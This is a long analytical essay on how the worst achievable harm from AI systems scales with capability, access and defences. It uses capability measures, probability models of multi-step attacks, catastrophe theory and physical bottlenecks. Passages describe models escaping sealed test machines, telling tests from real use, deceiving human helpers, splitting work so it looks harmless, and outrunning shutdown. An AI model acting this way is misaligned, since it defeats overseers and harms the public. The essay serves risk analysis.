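# How the Worst Harm an AI System Could Cause Grows with Its Capability

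## What the worst achievable harm is and how to measure it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that used to require human thought, such as writing software, answering scientific questions, or operating a computer to reach a user's goal. The leading systems are general-purpose, meaning that a developer trains one model on a very large body of text and other data, and that model can do all of these tasks. This breadth makes it hard to say how much damage a system could do. The harm from a program that only sorts letters is mostly limited to missorted letters, but a model that writes good code can also write code for breaking into computers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, starts from the premise that more capable systems create larger risks. It sketches two ways the risk could grow, using curves it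 labels illustrative. In one, there is a long period in which catastrophes are possible, and in the other, a threat to everyone arrives abruptly.

### Maximum, expected, likely and observed harm

The maximum achievable harm of an AI system is the worst damage that any use, misuse or failure of the system could cause, given its access and the defences around it. People often confuse this with the expected harm or the harm that has happened so far.

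In a year of deliveries, a petrol lorry might have, to use invented numbers, a 90% chance of no accident, a chance of just under 10% of a collision that kills nobody, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching fire in a crowded tunnel and killing 100 people. The likely harm is none. The expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's deaths multiplied by its probability, is 0.01 deaths a year. The maximum achievable harm is 100 deaths. The observed harm after five years on the road might be a dented bumper.

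Observed harm sets an often very weak lower bound on what was achievable. The lorry in the example has a 99.95% chance of getting through five years without the tunnel fire, so we can learn almost nothing about the worst case from its clean record. Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. Safety rules often reduce the probability of harm without reducing the maximum. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. That brings expected harm close to zero, but the worst case is still the loss of everyone on a full aeroplane.

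A harm is achievable if a system can cause it with a success rate worth taking seriously when someone has set the system up to perform at its best. This excludes flukes, such as a program that prints random characters and happens to produce a working computer virus. The minimum success rate is a matter of judgement, and for very large harms a low rate may be enough.

### What the maximum depends on

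The worst achievable harm depends on access and defences as well as capability. The tanker is far less dangerous empty in a locked yard, and less dangerous in a tunnel with sprinklers than in one without. We can write the maximum harm as H(capability, access, defences). If U is the set of everything the system could do, or a person could make it do, with a given capability and access, then H is the largest damage that any course of action in U would cause against the defences in place. More capability or access can only add to U, so H never falls when either increases and the rest is held fixed. Better defences reduce the damage from each course of action.

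Access covers the tools, accounts, networks, money and machines the system can use. It includes actuators, meaning anything the system uses to change the physical world, from robots and industrial equipment to people who act on its behalf. Defences include safeguards the developer builds in, such as refusals and monitoring, and protections already in place in the wider world, such as software updates, backups, vaccines and police.

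The number of copies belongs under access, since each copy needs computing power. Copies can strike many targets at once. They can also make up for a low success rate. If an attack works 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). But attempts by copies of one model are not independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. (An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act in many steps.) The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third, so repetition helps only with the rest.

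Access and defences can greatly change the worst harm a model could cause, even when its capability stays the same. Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in ordinary business software. If it runs on a single computer with no network connection, and its overseers wipe the machine afterwards, the worst it can do is ruin the test or mislead the few people who read its output. If the same model runs on the live network of a hospital group, with an administrator's password, in a week when half the machines lack their security updates, the worst case includes locked patient records, disabled equipment and deaths in many hospitals.

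The first case holds only while the test machine stays sealed. If the machine has a flaw that the model can exploit, the model can reach the outside network even if its overseers did not intend it to. A model's access therefore depends partly on its capability, so H can grow faster with capability than tests at a fixed level of access would indicate.

A commercial product shows a milder version of the contrast. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want to use Mythos for work in those fields have to apply through a verification programme. Fable's worst case in these two fields is less severe than Mythos's if its safeguards hold, but anyone who bypasses them gets Mythos's capability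 without being vetted.

### Marginal harm

H includes all of the damage, even what people could have done without the AI. Marginal harm, the part the AI adds, is the worst that a given person or group could do with the system minus the worst they could do with only their existing resources, such as search engines, textbooks and colleagues. It depends heavily on who they are. A state laboratory that already knows how to make a dangerous pathogen gains little from a model that explains the method, while a novice might gain a great deal.

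The worst achievable harm can also stay the same while the danger grows. Suppose a hundred teams in the world can already carry out some terrible attack, and an AI system raises the number to ten thousand. The worst single event is no worse than before, but it is more probable because many more people can cause it. Grey and Segerie describe this effect when they write that one motivated person with AI assistance could do what previously took teams of experts and significant resources. Koessler and colleagues give an example of a limit on probability, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

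The choice of baseline can mislead. If ten similar models are on sale, each adds almost no harm beyond what the other nine make possible. Their developers could each truthfully report a marginal harm near zero, even though the models together add a lot of harm. Comparing with a world that has none of these models avoids the problem, although that world gets harder to reconstruct every year.

### Measuring capability

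METR expresses capability in human working time. For most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that the people it timed started the tasks without background.

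GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to Globaia, a site that charts METR's data, the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and the horizon had doubled every 129 days since 2023. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite used for these figures. This is because h is the task length at which successes and failures balance, so estimating it requires plenty of tasks on both sides of h. When an agent solves nearly every task in the suite, there are few failures to help locate h, and a handful of odd tasks can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks would help, but Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they become increasingly expensive to build and validate.

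METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article says that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present these tests, dated November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Even the shorter horizons are very uncertain, and the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reading of 17 hours could mean anything from about 7 to 39.

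Epoch AI, a research institute, instead combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models can then still be compared after the best ones have reached top marks on a single test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Globaia gives the record as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, compared with 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first "reasoning" models came out in September 2024.

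Both measures can miss things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

### Measuring harm, and why the axes matter

Harm is usually measured in deaths or money. A software failure that costs ten billion dollars and kills nobody is enormous by one measure and zero by the other, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Harms also differ in whether they can be reversed. Grey and Segerie use this difference to separate their two highest levels of severity. A catastrophe affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, while an existential disaster allows no recovery. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential disaster even if it killed few people.

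Whether harm seems to grow smoothly or suddenly depends on how one draws these axes. Suppose the worst case starts at one death and doubles with every step of capability. The table compares the height of the curve on a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal numbers of deaths, and on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Both axes end at the world's population, taken as 8.2 billion.

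| Doublings | Deaths in the worst case | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 0% | 30% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.01% | 61% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 13% | 91% |
| 33 | 8.2 billion (everyone) | 100% | 100% |

This is a straight line on the logarithmic axis. On the linear axis, it looks nearly flat for more than twenty steps, past the first million deaths, and then rises steeply, even though the process is the same throughout.

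The choice of capability axis also changes the shape of the curve. At one doubling every 129 days, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, while the Epoch index gains 14 points, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly five index points. If the worst harm were proportional to the time horizon, its plot would be a straight line against the horizon and an accelerating curve against the index. Equal ratios of time also don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

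A steady rise in general capability can also look like a jump on a particular task. Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark against its capability index, and the curves are S-shaped, some of them steep. If a model's chance of completing some attack followed a curve that rises from 12% to 88% over 12 index points, that rise would take about ten months at the current pace.

A claim that harm jumps needs to state which axis it uses. The most useful convention is to speak of a threshold only where the curve bends sharply upwards on a logarithmic harm axis, which means that harm has started multiplying at a faster rate. Harm that doubles steadily has no threshold in this sense, however bad the last few doublings are. The factor by which the worst case rises from one model to its successor, and the number of months between them, don't depend on how the capability axis is labelled. Defenders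 also have to work with these two numbers.

A death toll cannot exceed the number of people alive, so a curve of the worst achievable death toll against capability must flatten at extinction, if not earlier, and flattening at that level would not be reassuring. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born, or the futures of vast suffering that Grey and Segerie mention, would set the maximum harm higher.

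### Three ranges of capability

It is convenient to divide the capability axis into current systems, roughly human-level agents, and superintelligence.

Current systems are strong but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of real task that agents complete half the time is therefore a few hours at most, well short of the 17 hours METR found on cleaner tasks half a year earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from this kind of data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. His case is good for everyday work but weaker for harm, because the gains have been largest on tasks where a computer can check success automatically, such as break-ins, which either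 work or fail.

A roughly human-level agent could do most computer-based work about as well as a skilled professional. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. The term "human-level" understates what such an agent could do in practice. METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and an owner with enough computing power could run thousands of them.

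A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. None exists, and the time horizon could not properly measure one, since a task that no person can complete has no human working time.

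## Mathematical models of smooth growth and sudden jumps

An AI system can improve steadily at each part of an attack while its chance of completing the whole attack stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Whether harm grows smoothly or abruptly depends partly on how the parts of an attack combine. A few simple models cover most of the possibilities, but each model's result depends on an assumption that may not hold for real attacks.

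### Chains of steps

Suppose an operation needs n steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it. The chance that the whole operation succeeds is

P = p^n

One simulated cyberattack used to test AI agents has n = 32 steps. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole attack in about 0.08% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 19% of the time, and at 99%, about 72.5%.

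*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest chain a system can complete with a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, that is about 3 steps at p = 80%, 14 at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable chain ten times longer, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

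Each time the failure rate per step halves, the operation's chance of success, P, rises to roughly its square root. With successive halvings, a one-in-a-million chance becomes one in a thousand, then 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. The chance grows by the largest factors at first, when it is still too small for anyone to notice. On a logarithmic axis, the expected harm from this operation rises less with each halving, so it has no threshold.

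The maximum achievable harm does jump, because it only counts operations whose chance of success, P, reaches some minimum. If the minimum is 1% and the attack would kill 10,000 people, the worst case from this attack goes from zero to 10,000 deaths when P reaches 1%. With a minimum of 10%, the jump would come one halving of the failure rate later. P takes about 2.7 halvings to rise from 1% to 50%, however long the chain is. If the failure rate halved every 129 days, the pace at which METR's time horizons have doubled, that rise would take about a year.

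*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the chain model to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, and its 99% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time) is about 1/70 of its 50% horizon. The model also predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

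Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data, which suggested that an agent's risk of failing in the next minute falls as it gets further into a task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve can't establish this. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Zhao also compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence of a falling rate. For five of the most capable models in METR's older data, the runs are evidence against a falling rate, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

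The disagreement matters because the worst case may depend on attempts that are unlikely to succeed. For a task ten times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 0.1% chance of success. Ord's revised curve gives about 6%, and METR's S-shaped curve gives about 14% if its steepness b is 0.8. The last two curves fit METR's data about equally well, so whether a long operation counts as achievable may depend on which curve an analyst picks.

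### Retries and error correction

The formula p^n assumes that steps are independent and that a single error makes the whole task fail. Real agents' steps are not independent, because earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Planted mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason in writing before they answer, and one of these, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

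Suppose a system notices when a step has failed and can retry it up to r times, with the same chance of success p each time. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(r+1), which makes a 32-step operation much more likely to succeed.

| Success per attempt at a step | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
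| 99% | 72.5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who can save progress after each step has a far better chance than one who has to restart the whole operation after a failure. With 80% success per step and no retries within the chain, 100 independent attempts at the whole operation give only a 7.6% chance that at least one works.

Retrying also gives defenders more chances to notice. Suppose an attacker can retry each step without limit, but defenders detect each failed try with probability d and then end the operation. A step then succeeds with probability p/(p + (1 − p)d). At p = 80% and n = 32, the attack works 45% of the time if defenders catch a tenth of the failed tries, and 2.3% of the time if they catch half. Better detection cuts the attacker's chances about twentyfold here without making any single step harder. A physical bottleneck also limits the attacker's chances. If one step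 needs machinery and works 10% of the time with no second try, the whole operation can't succeed more than 10% of the time, however good the software gets.

A system can also correct errors before it acts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

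1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of a wrong result shrinks exponentially as k grows if p is above 50%. Voting makes a wrong result more likely when p is below 50%. A system built from small models used this method to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

Voting makes the rise steeper. For a 32-step chain with k = 10, the chance of completing it is about 2% when single answers are right 55% of the time, 58% when they are right 60% of the time, and 99% when they are right 70% of the time. A small gain in capability can therefore take an operation from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The puzzle suits the method unusually well, though, because the researchers could define every step in advance and the most likely answer to each was the right one. A hacker inside an unfamiliar network has no list of steps,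 and votes don't help if every copy of the model shares the same misconception.

Gains on more realistic work have been smaller. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a manager and an auditor to the model that does the work, so that the system checks each piece before starting the next. With the same underlying model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, the share of tasks completed rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on one benchmark, but only from 2.8% to 8.3% on a benchmark of desktop computer work. Newer models also do worse on longer chains of steps. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code that simulates three-dimensional scenes, GPT-6 Astra's scores on one set of 13-step tasks were about a fifth of its scores on short ones. Its scores fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. Someone could therefore suddenly increase the worst harm a public model could cause by building better software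 around it, without any new training.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these sudden jumps in ability might be an artifact of the scoring. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the jumps appeared with all-or-nothing scores, such as whether an answer matched exactly, while scores that gave partial credit rose smoothly.

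The chain model also applies to exact-match scores. If a language model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, its exact-match score is p^5. As p goes from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Steady improvement in per-digit accuracy can therefore look like a new ability appearing to someone who looks only at exact matches.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate about sudden jumps, reports that some can remain under smoother measures, for instance when training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two distinct groups. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of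 layers. This is a real threshold in capability, but it comes from one artificial task and tells us little about whether dangerous skills would appear in the same way.

Schaeffer's reply applies to harm only where a partial success does partial damage. Researchers can choose how to score a benchmark, but not how an attack turns into damage. Ransomware that locks half of a hospital's computers may do about half the damage, but a pathogen that someone designs and fails to grow infects nobody. The damage from the pathogen really does jump, even if every skill behind it improved smoothly.

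The reply is more useful for forecasting. Testers who count completed steps can see a system's success rate per step rise from 80% to 95% while it still fails most full attempts. This warns them of a jump they would miss if they recorded only completed attacks, but it works only if they know roughly which steps an attack needs.

### Harm as a sum of many tasks

Much harm comes from many separate acts, such as fraud against thousands of victims. Suppose task i becomes possible at capability c_i and then causes damage d_i. The total damage at capability c is the sum of d_i over every task with c_i ≤ c. If there are 1,000 kinds of scam, each causing $1 million in damage, and the capabilities they require are spread evenly over a 100-point scale, each extra point of capability makes ten more scams possible and adds $10 million in damage. The total grows almost linearly even though each scam becomes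 possible suddenly.

METR's data have some of this structure. Nguyen and Fithian, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either solved the task every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. The curve of success against task length can therefore be smooth even when performance on many individual tasks changes abruptly.

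Total damage grows smoothly only if no single task accounts for much of it. With a heavy tail, where a few very large events cause much of the damage, one new task can outweigh all the others. The worst single event behaves differently from the total because it is a maximum rather than a sum. Suppose 1,000 operations become possible in random order, and doubling a damage threshold halves the number of operations that exceed it. On average, the worst case increases only six or seven times after the first operation. Half of those increases at least double it, and one in ten multiplies it by ten or more. Total damage could therefore grow fairly steadily for years while the worst case stayed the same and then jumped.

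The weak point of this example is its assumption that operations become possible in random order. If the most damaging operations are also the hardest, they become possible last, and the worst case rises more often and in smaller steps. Testing this would require estimates of both difficulty and damage for a wide range of attacks, because a smooth trend in general capability doesn't show how the two are related.

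### Folds and cusps

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how a small change in conditions can make a system jump from one stable state to another. For example, a ball may rest in a valley that slowly gets shallower until it disappears, and the ball then rolls to a different valley some distance away. Mathematicians call this a fold. *Macroscopic approximation methods for the analysis of adaptive networked agent-based models* (2019) defines it as a stable resting point colliding with an unstable one, after which both disappear. A cusp involves a second condition that determines whether there are two valleys at all. Beyond a certain value of that condition, only one valley remains, and the ball moves without jumping.

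A standard equation for the cusp is

dx/dt = a + bx − x³

Here x is the state of the system, and a and b are the two conditions. With b = 1, the system starts in the lower valley, at x = −1 and a = 0. As a rises, x increases gradually to about −0.58, then jumps to about 1.15 when a passes 0.385. Returning a to zero doesn't undo the jump, because the system only returns to the lower valley once a falls below −0.385. If b is negative, x changes smoothly whether a rises or falls. A fold is therefore more worrying than a steep curve, because after the jump people may have to undo far more than the change that caused it.

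Perrier (2025) applies these ideas to AI in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Here x is some property of an AI system, such as how misaligned it is, and a control parameter α fluctuates at random. The loss is zero while α is below a critical value and depends on x once α is above it. Perrier states a theorem that, for very large losses, the probability of exceeding a given loss is nearly the same as the probability that α crosses the critical value. If that were right, keeping α away from the critical value would limit the risk of catastrophe.

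The theorem assumes the jump, so it can't be evidence that AI systems jump. It requires x to grow without limit as α comes down towards the critical value from above. Perrier's example of a fold doesn't meet this condition. In that example, x grows like the square root of the distance past the critical value, so the loss is smallest just after the crossing and becomes very large only when α is far past it. The example also produces no heavy tail by itself. If α follows an exponential distribution above the critical value and the loss equals x, very large losses are even rarer than very large values of α.

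Perrier suggests that in the real world α might be computing power, the degree of agency or the intensity of attacks, and leaves the choice open. There are no data, so nobody could use the model to say which systems are close to a critical value, or whether one exists.

A fold is more convincing when it follows from a described mechanism. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) derives its folds from equations for how people's skills and their use of AI affect each other. It also calculates the rate of switching above which the two stable outcomes merge into one. Readers can therefore check its assumptions, although the model is about skills, not disasters. A system whose copies multiply faster than people can shut them down would also have a threshold with a clear mechanism.

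### Accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive view, a superintelligence causes one abrupt, overwhelming event. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single AI system has the power to destroy civilisation. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and rights violations have weakened institutions and made people distrustful. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

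The only curve of rising disruption in Kasirzadeh's paper is illustrative, and the paper leaves simulations to future work. In a toy model, let resilience R start at 100, and let the chance of a shock larger than R in a given year be (10/R)². The risk of collapse is then 1% a year at first, 4% when resilience has fallen to 50, and 25% at 20. If people repair institutions as fast as AI damages them, the risk stays at 1%. The accumulative view therefore depends on damage outpacing repair for a long time. Kasirzadeh gives reasons to fear this but does not measure either rate.

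In the function H(capability, access, defences), accumulation weakens the defences. The worst harm a given model could cause then rises even if nobody improves the model or gives it more access, and tests of the model alone would not detect the increase.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread widely, but weaker evidence that the world couldn't recover from one, since it recovered from much of that disruption.

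Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes the related argument that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make each other worse, and that the combination could be catastrophic. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Suppose two disasters would each kill 1,000 people if they struck separately, but 3,000 each if they struck at once and overwhelmed emergency services. The total would rise from 2,000 deaths to 6,000. Bales describes several ways that AI could weaken society's response, including unrest over inequality, exhausted institutions, wealthy people who feel protected and see no need to act, and disinformation that stops people agreeing on what is wrong.

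This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Bales assumes that change stays slow enough for people to follow and that no AI has unlimited ambitions, at least at first. A society in this condition would also be easier to take over, so the capability an AI would need for a takeover depends partly on the state of the society it faces.

Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, which leaves out interactions that reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI more carefully, and AI could help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. Without an estimate of these effects, we can't use the model to determine whether the combined harm would be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate harms.

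## Limits set by materials, energy, compute and machinery

An AI system needs chips and electricity to run, and it can affect the physical world only through machines or people. A plan for an attack, for example, hurts nobody until someone or something carries it out. If these inputs are scarce and better thinking can't replace them, the worst harm the system could cause should level off even as it becomes more capable.

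### Complementary inputs

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. A bakery with one oven gains something from a better baker, but it can't bake more bread than the oven holds. A simple formula for the output Y from intelligence I and physical input P, with equal weight on each, is

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

If the physical input P stays at 1, raising intelligence I from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82. No amount of intelligence can raise output above 2, so the physical input is a bottleneck.

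In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) call this levelling-off "intelligence saturation". Kording, a neuroscientist, gave Penn Today the example of restacking books on a table. A cleverer person might do it faster, but moving the books by hand takes a certain minimum time.

The model divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that needs a person or machine on site. It is meant to explain how production and wages change as AI takes over the remote work. In the main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. The model does not include attackers, defenders or victims.

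Output has a ceiling because the two inputs are assumed to be complements. The ceiling's height depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table applies the paper's formula to three elasticities from the paper, with its baseline weight of 20% on the physical input. Output starts at 1, and the physical input stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 1,000 times | With unlimited intelligence |
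|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 0.6 (baseline) | 4.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 154 | 1.95 million |

At an elasticity of 0.9 there is still a ceiling, but it is far too high to be reassuring. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so Kording and Marinescu took their value of 0.6 from research on how US manufacturers trade off machines against labour. They also have indirect evidence of saturation, such as the fact that information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth even while computers got exponentially cheaper. This supports treating the inputs as complements, but it doesn't distinguish an elasticity of 0.6 from one of 0.9. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which also studies physical limits on growth, simply assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks.

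Economists use these models to study whether output can grow without limit, but for harm it matters more where the limit lies. If AI can multiply the harm a group could do by at most eleven, a group that could kill 100 people without AI could kill up to about 1,100 with it, and a government that could already kill 100 million could kill up to about 1.1 billion.

### From production to destruction

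The formula for the most AI could add to production can also be used to estimate how much an attacker could take away. With equal weights and intelligence (I) at 1, cutting the physical input from 1 to 0.1 reduces output by 82%, whereas infinite intelligence could at most double it. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, the same cut would reduce output by only 45%. So the more economists are right that thought can't replace electricity, transport and machines, the more a society suffers when it loses them. Spare parts, stockpiles and quick repairs reduce the damage.

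Production depends on every essential input, so an attacker can disrupt it by removing just one. A hospital needs power, water, drugs and staff to treat patients, and losing any of them for long would seriously disrupt care.

Destruction can also use energy and equipment that are already in place. A spark can burn down a forest because the forest supplies the fuel. Reservoirs, fuel depots, arsenals and organisms that reproduce can also do damage out of proportion to the effort needed to trigger it. When we apply the formula to harm, P therefore has to include everything the system can take control of or trigger, not just what it or its user owns.

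A cap set by machinery can become a threshold if a more capable AI system can seize more machinery. Suppose an attacker owns one unit of machinery, and another 999 units sit behind computer defences that the system can break through once its capability, I, reaches 100. With equal weights on capability and machinery and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, harm jumps from 1.98, just under the original ceiling of 2, to 182 when the system gets through. Anyone who had seen harm level off as I rose from 10 to 99 would have had good reason to think that physical limits were holding.

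The numbers are invented, and real machinery is rarely so exposed. Governments guard their most dangerous weapons and keep many controls off networks. Much stored energy is also far from large numbers of people. Physical limits are strongest when an attack requires new manufacturing, because the attackers need materials, equipment and practice, and often fail several times before they succeed. Physical limits also make it much harder to kill everyone than to kill very many people, since some people live in remote places and others can isolate themselves once they know of the danger. Intelligence saturation is therefore a fairly good argument about attacks that require building something new, but a poor one when attackers only have to switch off or set off something that already exists.

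### People as actuators

An AI system without robots can still act through people by paying them, deceiving them about their task, or persuading them that the task is right. Much of this would look like ordinary business, since couriers, contractors and laboratories often work for customers they have never met.

Unlike machines, people can refuse to help, ask awkward questions or call the police. If each person who helps with an operation has an independent 5% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody does is 60% with ten helpers, 8% with fifty and 0.6% with a hundred. The need for human help therefore limits operations that take hundreds of people much more than those that take a few.

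Deception weakens this limit. An AI system could divide the work so that each piece looks harmless, which makes each helper less likely to raise the alarm, although dividing the work also adds steps that can go wrong. A government or a movement with loyal followers hardly faces this limit, because its members help knowingly and willingly.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that rulers have always needed their citizens as soldiers and taxpayers, which has helped to keep rulers accountable. An automated arsenal would need no defence workers to build it and ever fewer soldiers to use it. Robots could therefore increase the worst achievable harm even where people could physically do the same work, because soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

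### Robots in 2026

Robots are still a minor way for AI systems to act on the world. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the industry's own association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year. That is about one robot for every 1,600 people. At 9% a year, the number would double in eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, according to Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. The IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*.

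Most of these machines do fixed tasks inside factories. Humanoid robots, which might one day work anywhere people do, are far rarer. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* reports that manufacturers sold only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025. Customers bought many of those to generate training data for AI models, and carmakers testing them typically use fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, but humanoid robots have not yet been proven in ordinary work.

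Industrial robots have also fallen in price much more slowly than AI. Kording and Marinescu report that the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a fivefold fall in thirty years. The price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months, so it falls fivefold in about fourteen months.

### Dependence on human-run infrastructure

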